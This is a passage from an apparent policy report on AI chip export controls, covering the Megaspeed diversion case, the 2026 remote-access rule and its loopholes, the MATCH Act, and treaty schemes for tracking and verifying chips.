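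Some or all of the missing chips could have been in warehouses, in transit or at sites that Nvidia had not counted, so Epoch AI included the possibility that none had gone to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites later reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says that some of the chips may have gone to China.

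C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, describes Megaspeed's ownership as opaque and reports that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. The company's ownership matters legally even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that, since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever they operate. BIS confirmed this requirement in guidance issued on 31 May 2026, after the AI Diffusion Rule and its abandonment had left some doubt about it.

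US officials have also accused a former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence. Shepardson and Freifeld report that China has denied this and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia denied sharing sensitive information when he appeared before Congress. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no reason to believe its products had been diverted.

A chip registry could have settled much of the dispute. If it had listed all 136,000 chips and 50,000 were missing, checking ten at random would have had about a 99% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Megaspeed would then have had to explain where particular chips were, and investigators could easily have tested an innocent explanation. Without a list, investigators can compare only totals, which are consistent with many explanations.

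### Attempts to stop smuggling through Malaysia

Malaysia's role had worried US officials for some time. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computers there in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Growth on this scale justified asking where the servers were going, although Malaysia was building many data centres at the time and buyers may have rushed to order before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect.

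Fortune (2025) reports that the United States asked Malaysia in March 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Malaysia's trade minister said the aim was to make sure servers went where they were supposed to and did not "suddenly move to another ship". Malaysia set up a task force, then introduced a permit rule for exports and transit in July. BIS added its own licence requirement in November 2026.

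It is too early to know whether these steps have worked. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling rose from 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, but one reason was that the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, which gave Chinese buyers a stronger motive to buy smuggled chips. The prosecutions of 2026 may have reduced smuggling. The licence requirement for Malaysia should also make front companies harder to use there, though smugglers can move to a country where sellers still need no licence.

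### Why renting chips abroad was lawful

US export law covers shipping a chip and transferring controlled software or technology. A customer in Beijing who rents computing power from a data centre in Johor receives only the results, not the chip or its design, so the BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014 left such rentals outside the rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says that BIS took a similar view of software on American servers, as long as foreign users could not download it or receive its code.

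The result was an odd distinction between owning and renting. A Chinese company needed a licence to put its own H200s in Malaysia, but it could generally rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without one. It could also bring a model it had trained on them back to China. The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of some advanced models.

There is no reliable public figure for how much computing power Chinese companies have rented abroad, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes it. Fortune (2025) described a reported case in which Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and bring the models back to China. The Malaysian government said it was looking into the reports. Because the engineers carried the data by hand, nobody could have detected the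 project by monitoring internet traffic between the two countries. The data centres' customer records and visitor logs would have been better evidence.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS's new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to certain data centres, and in some cases to keep using chips that are already there. Morrison Foerster and the rule's own text give these main terms:

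| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who needs a licence? | Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the chips with "knowledge" of the restricted use |
| Which data centres? | Those abroad, in any country, that provide significant computing power to restricted customers |
| Which customers? | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo |
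| What is significant? | More than 12 million TPP at one data centre or across linked ones |
| What is exempt? | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media |
| What about existing services? | The data centre must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
| How does BIS decide? | Case by case |

The threshold equals 759 H200s or 334 B200s. At full speed, 759 H200s could repeat GPT-3's training in about five days, but they would need more than five years to complete the trillion-weight run described earlier. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover any data centre that could train a leading model for a Chinese customer within a reasonable time.

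Data centres count as linked if their operator networks them so that they share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. Suppose the Malaysian company rented 700 H200s in Johor and 100 in Penang to a firm in Beijing. Neither site would pass the threshold alone, but together they would pass it, with 12.7 million TPP. If the sites were linked, the company would need a licence.

The rule also applies if the customers change after delivery. If the Malaysian company bought its chips for local universities and later began renting 1,000 of them to the Beijing firm, that change of use could count as an in-country transfer even though no chip had moved. The company could not avoid the rule by building the chips into a larger foreign-made system, because the usual exception for small amounts of American content does not apply.

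BIS's legal position is less certain for services that began before the rule. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about their legal status contestable. A data centre that misses the February deadline will, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that wants to expand, but much weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs.

Customers can look for other ways around the rule:

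- **Splitting the work.** A Beijing firm could rent 700 H200s from each of 14 unrelated cloud companies, for 9,800 in total, while each supplier stayed under the limit. Training one large model across so many sites would be slow, but the firm could easily run finished models or many small experiments on them.
- **Hiding the customer.** A front company in Singapore could sign the contract. The rule makes data centres investigate who owns and controls their customers, but they face the same hidden shareholdings that make buyers of chips hard to check.
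- **Misusing the exemption.** A social media company could rent 5,000 chips for its recommender system and use some of them to train a language model. To detect this, the data centre would have to know something about what the chips were computing, and customers usually want to keep that private.
- **Renting in the United States.** The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not appear to apply to chips that have never left the country.

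EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports that Singapore's government was consulting companies about the effect on their business. The government also said it did not condone using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls.

The annual defence bill released on 8 December would strengthen the rule's legal basis. Chris McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. BIS could still adjust the details, but a later administration could not simply drop the requirement the way the AI Diffusion Rule was dropped. A clear instruction from Congress would also help BIS answer companies that argue renting out a chip is not an export.

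### Chips that companies have already sold

Even a perfect system for new chips would not cover the many chips that already exist. Epoch AI has counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and that the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips therefore have no known owner.

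Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres had located only about 15% of the chips, or roughly 3 million. The survey looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources, so governments with access to company records could find many more. Most of the traced chips belong to large cloud companies that could produce an inventory if a law required one.

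Adding features to older chips is much harder than registering them. Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020, has no factory-built secret key for attestation. Nvidia could send a key in a software update, but the chip's owner could copy it to another computer, which could then respond to attestation requests in the chip's place. A software update also can't add secure boot, which depends on the chip's circuits.

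The H100 and H200 could support timed replies after a software update, but the difficulty is getting owners to install it. A large cloud company that wants more chips would probably agree if BIS made the update a condition of its next licence. A smuggler would refuse, and BIS could not force the update onto a chip it could not find.

For chips without built-in security, inspectors could use equipment outside the chip, such as cameras and meters that record power use and network traffic. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether such methods can cover every case. These methods are practical mainly at large sites, where one set of equipment can monitor thousands of chips.

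Chips already in use provide a smaller share of the world's AI computing power each year. Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months. If the total stock grows at the same rate, today's chips will provide about 40% of the total in a year and 16% in two years, even if none of them wear out. At that rate, starting a feature requirement nine months late would roughly double the amount of computing power it doesn't cover.

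The shrinking share does little to help enforce a fixed limit on model size. A stock of 100,000 unregistered H100s will be as capable in 2030 as it is now, and better training methods will let its owner do more with it.

### Chinese chips as a substitute

Buyers who dislike American terms can look for another supplier, most likely Huawei. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It also expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, and Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

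High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. Chinese manufacturers cannot yet make enough of it, and US controls restrict supplies from abroad. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. In some scenarios it would still grow, but much more slowly than Nvidia's.

Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, including chips made in China, has ended up in China, and 72% in the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

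Chinese developers have also had trouble with domestic chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its work for users on Western hardware.

### Whether strict terms drive buyers to Huawei

Chip companies argue that strict terms drive away customers who can still get computing power elsewhere. On this view, Huawei wins the sales, spends the revenue on better chips and attracts programmers who would otherwise have written software for Nvidia. Huang has said that China is "right behind us" in AI chips. If he is right, a buyer who refused a location check could soon get a similar product elsewhere, and the United States would lose both the sale and the location information.

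The production figures are the strongest argument against this objection. If new terms led the buyers of a tenth of Nvidia's output to turn to Huawei instead, Huawei would have to make at least 2.5 times its entire 2026 output for them, on top of what it makes for its current customers. The Malaysian company would need about 20,000 Ascend 950s to match the speed of its 10,000 H200s. It would compete for them with Chinese companies that already want more chips than they can get, and it would risk US penalties for using them.

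Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia, although Chinese hardware has improved by many measures. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's deliberately weakened H20 chips before the restrictions of April 2025. They wanted the H20 partly for its fast memory, but it had only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed. Since demand for Nvidia was strong enough to sell so many weakened chips, most buyers would probably accept a full-strength one with a location check.

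China's own curbs on Nvidia purchases, which the think tank IFP linked to promoting domestic chips, affect Nvidia's sales there more than American conditions do. Nvidia could lose much of the Chinese market even if the United States removed every condition, so losing those sales is poor evidence that the conditions are too strict.

McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, concludes that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should remain. That conclusion is well supported for the next few years and for buyers who need thousands of fast chips, but less so for a small company that only wants to run trained models, since a few hundred slower chips may be enough. Huawei could supply some such companies to enter new markets, even while short of chips at home.

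The reply also depends on other controls still working. Huawei could supply many more buyers if it obtained large amounts of foreign memory or better manufacturing equipment, which the MATCH Act in the defence bill is meant to prevent. A government that imposes strict terms on chip sales should therefore watch Huawei's memory supply as closely as its sales abroad.

### Signs that a control is failing

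A high resale price for smuggled chips suggests that chips are scarce and that the controls are restricting supply. Smuggled chips typically sold in China for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price in 2024 and 2025. By October 2026 sellers were asking more than $100,000 per chip, over three times the assumed American price of $30,000. A fall towards the official price while demand remained strong would be more worrying, because it would mean that large numbers of chips were getting through.

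Most of the other signs also have innocent explanations. They are reasons to check a buyer or a route, and several together are much stronger evidence than any one alone.

| Sign | Example | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale price in China falls towards the official price | None yet; the price rose in 2026 | Demand has fallen, or legal imports have risen | Dealers' stock and legal deliveries |
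| Sales to a small market grow suddenly | Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia rose 366% in a year | New data centres are opening | Power connections and building sites |
| Two countries' trade records disagree | China recorded $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, which recorded $0.6 billion | Different accounting methods | Individual shipments and their declared contents |
| A data centre is too small for its orders | Company-1 in the Super Micro indictment | More sites are under construction | Floor space, cooling and electricity bills |
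| A buyer has fewer chips than it imported | Megaspeed: 136,000 imported, 86,000 counted | Chips are in storage or at other sites | Serial numbers and signed replies |
| One serial number appears in two places | Copied labels in several smuggling schemes | A clerical error | Signed replies from both chips |
| Dealers in China advertise large stocks | Listings implied about 100,000 H100s in late 2024 | Several dealers list the same chips, or have none | Test purchases and serial numbers |
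| A customer rents just under 12 million TPP from several cloud companies | None public since the rule began | The customer wants backup suppliers | Common owners and total use |
| Huawei wins large orders outside China | Its 2026 output is under 4% of Nvidia's | Buyers want a second supplier | Whether buyers had refused American terms |

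## Extending the controls to other countries

One country's export controls stop a buyer only if no other country will supply the same product. The United States and Taiwan control most of the AI chip supply, but the machines that make chips also come from the Netherlands and Japan, where the rules are looser. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced chip factories. The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) reports that China has imported hundreds of Dutch immersion machines, which print fine patterns by shining deep-ultraviolet light through a film of water.

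Suppose Applied Materials has to turn down a Chinese factory's $10 million order for an etching tool, and Tokyo Electron fills it. The factory still gets its tool, and the revenue that Applied Materials loses gives its competitor more money for research. Conditions on chip sales have the same weakness. If the Malaysian company could buy a comparable chip from another country without a location check, Nvidia would lose the order and BIS would not learn where the chip was.

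Governments can try to close such gaps in three ways:

| Approach | Who has to agree | Why they would comply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure on allies | A few supplier countries | They need American technology and goodwill | Allies resent it, and barred buyers develop substitutes |
| A club with common terms | Any state that meets the standard | Members can buy chips and sell AI products to each other | Outsiders can build a separate supply |
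| A treaty that includes rivals | Every state with a large chip supply | Each side's limits depend on the other's | Each side has to trust the other's reports and hardware |

### Pressure on allies: the MATCH Act

Japan and the Netherlands followed the US controls of October 2022 with less restrictive ones. Fortune (2024) reported that the US was still pressing both countries to stop repairing restricted machines in China. Japan's controls also differed from the US ones in principle. An unnamed Japanese official said in Reuters' *As Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China* that Japan would not presume denial and would allow exports whenever possible. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* explains that Japan based its controls on the broad legal aim of maintaining international peace and security, which let it avoid naming China as the target.

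The MATCH Act would replace this persuasion with a deadline. The version introduced in April 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), sets out these steps:

1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the tools and Chinese factories to be covered.
2. They immediately begin talks with each allied country that makes such tools, asking it to refuse sales and servicing as the United States does.
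3. Within 150 days, they certify to Congress either that the country has adopted matching controls or that diplomacy has failed. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the country is taking verifiable steps.
4. Where diplomacy has failed, Commerce extends US jurisdiction to that country's tools and refuses licences to sell or service them.
5. Commerce may lift these controls if the ally later adopts its own, and must restore them if the ally weakens its rules.

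The list of covered tools includes any tool that China and other countries of concern cannot make at competitive quality and in enough volume to meet 75% of their own demand. It automatically includes immersion lithography machines and the tools that make vertical connections through stacked chips, which high-bandwidth memory needs. Hardly any modern tool could fall outside US jurisdiction, because it is enough for the tool to have any American content or to contain a chip presumably made with American technology.

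Congressional negotiators put a softer version into the defence bill of December 2026. Chris McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of "several" critical tools that China can currently buy, which suggests a much shorter list than April's. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) had reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the act too broad and thought it might have to wait, but the bill's release settled the question of timing. If the April deadlines survived and the president signed the bill at the end of December, allies would have until late May 2027, or late August with an extension.

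How much the act would slow Chinese chip production depends on the tool. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk expect chipmaking machines in China to stop working within a year without foreign servicing. ChinaTalk doubts this, because ASML and Tokyo Electron employ Chinese engineers in China who could keep repairing the machines for another employer. Parts are a bigger problem than repairs, because lithography machines regularly need new laser components, though a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply some of them. Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the required standard, but China has no good replacement for ASML's lithography machines. A short list of controlled tools that kept lithography could therefore preserve much of the act's effect.

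### How the Netherlands, Japan and China responded

The Dutch government told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). In December he cut short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington.

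Chinese customers accounted for about a fifth of revenue at the Dutch company ASML, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, reported that JP Morgan had cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. The Netherlands had joined Pax Silica in June, partly hoping to convince Congress that it was a reliable partner and that further restrictions were unnecessary. Joining did not keep the MATCH Act out of the defence bill, so other governments may expect little in return for doing the same.

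Japan has similar interests. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets, along with ASML. In 2024 China threatened severe economic reprisals if Japan tightened its controls, and Toyota privately warned Japanese officials that China might cut off critical minerals. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chip maker Nexperia, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants, and carmakers ran short of parts. An ally that adopts American rules can therefore suffer much of the harm from a policy that Washington chose.

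China has objected to the MATCH Act and the two other chip bills. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes an embassy spokesperson who called on the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. China could also retaliate by reinstating its 2025 controls on goods containing Chinese rare earths, which it has suspended. ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese officials might react less strongly to a law imposed by Congress than to a presidential order, since the president could say the decision was not his. If China retaliated anyway, it would probably harm Japan and the Netherlands as well.

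The United States tried this kind of pressure in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk considers the MATCH Act less risky because it follows years of talks, and because tool sales matter mainly to a few companies, whereas the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy security.

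ASML would also find it harder to defy the United States than a pipeline builder did, since its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego. But American officials could hardly cut ASML off completely, because TSMC cannot make Nvidia's chips without ASML's machines, and the harshest penalty would disrupt America's own chip supply. Fines are a more believable threat, and a negotiated settlement with the Dutch is more likely than either penalty. The Senate text calls a diplomatic agreement with incentives the best and most sustainable way to align controls.

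### A club of certified states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed a wider arrangement that relies less on one country's orders. A new International AI Organization would set standards for overseeing civilian AI and certify jurisdictions that met them, leaving the certification of companies to national regulators. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to them.

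If Malaysia were certified, the company in Johor could order its 10,000 H200s under rules that a Malaysian regulator enforced. That regulator could search buildings, summon witnesses and demand company records, which BIS needs Malaysian help to do. If Malaysia were not certified, no seller in a certified state could fill the order, so the company would have a strong reason to lobby its government for better oversight.

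Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and national authorities impose consequences when oversight falls short. In November 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded Malaysia's safety rating, which put pressure on Malaysia's regulator by stopping the country's airlines from adding flights to the United States. The FAA restored the rating in 2022.

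The drawback is that a certificate describes a government's oversight, while it is usually companies that divert chips. A dishonest buyer in a well-run country would get chips more easily than an honest university in a badly run one. The club would still need checks on individual buyers, and it would have to withdraw certificates from states that stopped carrying out those checks. Members would find that hard when the state was a military ally or a large customer.

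A founding group would not need many members, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have nearly all of the leading designers, advanced factories, lithography makers and memory suppliers outside China. Pax Silica already includes several of these countries, but it coordinates supply chains and does not certify anyone's oversight of AI.

### Three regimes that tied trade to compliance

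Governments have used trade restrictions to enforce common rules on ozone-depleting chemicals, diamonds and nuclear goods.

| Regime | Trade rule | How breaches come to light | How members decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | No trade in listed chemicals with states outside the treaty | National reports and measurements of the atmosphere | Two-thirds majority for tighter limits on listed chemicals |
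| Kimberley Process (2003) | Rough diamonds move only between participants, with a government certificate | Trade statistics and visits by other participants | Consensus |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) | Listed goods go only to buyers whose governments accept conditions, including inspections | International inspections and intelligence | Consensus |

The Montreal Protocol achieved the most. Every country has joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. Its ban on trading these substances with non-members made it costly to stay out. Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) cites South Korea, which had expanded its production of the chemicals but joined after facing exclusion from Western markets. The treaty also accommodated states that were reluctant to join by letting members keep trading with any non-member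 that proved it was following the rules.

But the ban only partly explains its success. Chemical companies invented substitutes, developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and richer countries paid for much of their transition. A state that wants to train the largest AI models has no adequate substitute for fast AI chips. Scientists can also detect illicit emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals in the atmosphere, whereas a hidden data centre leaves no such trace. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned chemical, and others later traced much of it to eastern China.

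The treaty's members also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them, but concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible. Trager's import rule would be even harder to apply. Customs officers could not tell whether a car's designers had used an uncertified AI model, so the club would probably have to rely on its control of chips, which officials can count.

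Under the Kimberley Process, governments seal rough diamonds in tamper-resistant containers and certify that rebel groups did not profit from them. Its participants account for more than 99% of the world's production. In 2004 they expelled the Republic of Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than it could explain, and readmitted it three years later. The scheme's effect on the trade in conflict diamonds is hard to measure, because the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended at about the time it began.

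Governance has been a bigger weakness of the Kimberley Process than paperwork. In 2008 Zimbabwean soldiers killed miners while seizing the Marange diamond fields, but the scheme defined conflict diamonds only as those that financed rebels, so it did not cover abuses by governments. Members allowed exports from Marange in 2011, and the campaign group Global Witness left in protest. Chips are easier to trace than diamonds because each chip's identity can be verified with a secret key. But better tracing would not help a chip agreement if members could veto action against themselves, or if its rules covered diversion to a rival but not misuse within member countries.

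The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a closer match, since it also deals with a technology that has civilian and military uses. It formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. Since 1992 its members have generally agreed to sell major nuclear items only to states that accept international inspections of all their nuclear activities. This has made secret programmes slower and more expensive but has not stopped all of them. In 2008 the members exempted India from this rule after American lobbying.

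Smugglers also worked through countries outside the group. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network used a factory in Malaysia to make centrifuge parts for Libya, until officials intercepted a shipment in October 2003. A chip club would face this problem on a larger scale, because nearly all governments want AI chips, which factories produce by the million, while most governments don't want nuclear weapons and buy few reactors.

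### Treaties that track every new chip

A club of countries can deny chips to outsiders, but limiting what a rival country does with chips it makes itself would require a treaty that the rival had signed. Several researchers have described how such a treaty could work.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would first locate all the chips through declarations, visits and monitoring at the factories, then use cameras or on-chip location checks to confirm that the chips had not moved. Inspectors could use visits and cameras immediately, but most of the technical methods need years of research. Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology.

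Inspectors would check how owners used the chips by adding up the computing time. A site with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days available in a month. If the owner can prove how it used 95% of them, 15,000 remain unexplained. That is enough for a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which takes about 11,600 chip-days at full speed, but far too little for one of 10<sup>25</sup>. The inspectors therefore only have to show that the unexplained time is too little for a violation, without identifying every task.

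The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, combines a registry and production tracking with limits built into the hardware, including remote shut-offs. In Shavit's scheme, an international consortium could act as the inspector, so that no country would be inspected only by a rival's officials. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven included a registry of chip locations and six included production tracking. Two, including Aguirre's, had no measures for finding hidden sites.

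### New chips and hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten asked what happens to enforcement as the computing power needed for a violation falls, which they expect because better training methods achieve the same result with fewer operations. If methods became ten times as efficient, a treaty would have to cut its computing limit to a tenth to prohibit the same models.

They concluded that tracking new chips would still work. Inspectors follow each chip from fabrication through packaging to a monitored site, so the method does not depend on how many chips a violator needs, although stealing a few during transport would become more useful. Nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because such plants are too large and complex. In the worst case, governments could halt production at the few plants that exist.

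Finding hidden sites gets much harder. Proposals set very different limits on a single training run. Aguirre would prohibit runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit at 10<sup>25</sup>, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 10<sup>24</sup>. The table shows how many H100s a violator would need to reach each limit in 100 days at full speed, and what inspectors would have to find.

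| Proposal | Limit (operations) | H100s needed | Approximate power | What the site could look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> | 116,000 | 116 MW | A very large data centre with extensive water cooling |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> | 1,160 | 1.2 MW | A building with air-cooled chillers, like a hospital or hotel |
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> | 116 | 0.1 MW | Roughly a 12-metre shipping container |

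Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated search of satellite images that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Electricity records are little better for finding small sites, because a steady load of 0.1 megawatts is common among medium-sized businesses, of which there are millions. Even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if a state worked hard to conceal them, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

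This result is a reason to start tracking new chips early, because nobody will have to search later for chips that are monitored from the factory onward. It also suggests that a treaty with a very low limit would depend heavily on whistleblowers and intelligence, whatever its rules for new chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only technical feasibility. They left out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which they acknowledged could prevent enforcement before any technical limit did. They also assumed that governments would carry out the controls and did not model how the United States and China would check on each other. A plan to halt production at TSMC, for instance, is technically simple but would require Taiwan's consent and cost the world economy a great deal.

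### Trusting the other side's hardware

A Chinese official offered American chips with a verification feature would have to believe that the feature reported only what the treaty required, and that it would not leak other data, slow the chips during a crisis or shut them down. An American official would worry that China could tamper with the feature, or obey the rules on its declared chips while secretly using others.

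Publishing the feature's design addresses part of the Chinese concern. Engineers on both sides could read the firmware's source code, compile it themselves and compare its digital fingerprint with that of the firmware on the chip. But this does not prove that the factory built the published circuit. The buyer has to take finished chips apart and photograph their layers to check that.

Puschner and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this method by making small changes to the designs of four chips and looking for them in electron-microscope images. They detected 37 of 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. An H100's features are much smaller, so inspectors would probably miss more changes.

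The parties could avoid this difficulty by putting the verification feature on a separate, simpler chip made with an older process. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. China could make its own copies from the shared design, and American inspectors could take some apart.

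Sampling protects the buyer well if the buyer chooses which chips to inspect. If the seller had altered 5% of a 10,000-chip order, taking apart 59 randomly chosen chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. At $30,000 a chip, this would cost about $1.8 million, or 0.6% of the order. A seller that altered only ten chips would probably escape detection, but if the buyer assigned chips to sites at random after delivery, the seller could not know which computers would contain the altered ones. The buyer could also route all the feature's messages through its own equipment and let out only the short signed replies that the treaty required.

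Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem. They need measurements to confirm that a container holds a warhead, but those measurements could reveal how the weapon works. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on devices that would take the measurements internally and show only a pass or a fail. British and Norwegian engineers later designed such a device together. The usual safeguard is to build several identical devices and let inspectors choose some at random to examine, while the host uses the others. These projects showed that rivals' engineers can cooperate on trusted equipment, but the programme with Russia ended without any inspection of a real stockpile. An AI chip is far more complicated than a radiation detector, so governments that want jointly designed features should not wait for a treaty to start work on them.

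Joint inspection would also have to cover each side's suppliers. If a Chinese factory processed 10,000 wafers a month, hid 2% of them, and got 30 good AI chips from each wafer, it could secretly produce 6,000 chips a month, or 72,000 a year. Under a low limit like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, even a small accounting error could hide a serious violation. Inspectors could compare the wafer count with purchases of high-bandwidth memory, which every such chip needs. They would also have to account for the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already taken into China, and China would want the same access to American stocks of chips.

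Foreign toolmakers are a useful source of information about Chinese chip production. ASML's engineers know where its machines are and roughly how heavily factories use them. If the MATCH Act ended their visits, Chinese production might fall, but outsiders would also know less about it. A government that may later want a treaty has to weigh that loss of information against the benefit of denying service now.

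### How long a seller's leverage lasts

Some people favour offering China verified chips soon because the offer will be worth less later. A buyer accepts inspections and location checks to get something it cannot make. As Chinese factories improve, China can more easily refuse these conditions, and chips made in China will contain only the features China chooses. On this view, denying China both chips and tools gives up this leverage and speeds up China's effort to replace them.

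The opposing view is that tool controls make the leverage last longer. Huawei will probably stay years behind Nvidia, partly because China has limited access to memory and advanced manufacturing. China was also pursuing self-sufficiency well before the MATCH Act. It has held back purchases of H200s that Washington was willing to allow, so its government already puts domestic production ahead of immediate access to better chips. The offer of chips may already win fewer concessions than the technical gap suggests.

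Scher and Thiergart combine parts of both positions. They note that export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments need to take part in a treaty. They also accept that strong export controls and security could make a treaty unnecessary for a time, if these measures kept the most advanced AI development in the United States.

Once China could supply itself with chips, the United States would have to offer something else, most obviously access to American data centres for inspections. Most of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, so China would have at least as much reason to want inspections there as the United States would have to want them in China.
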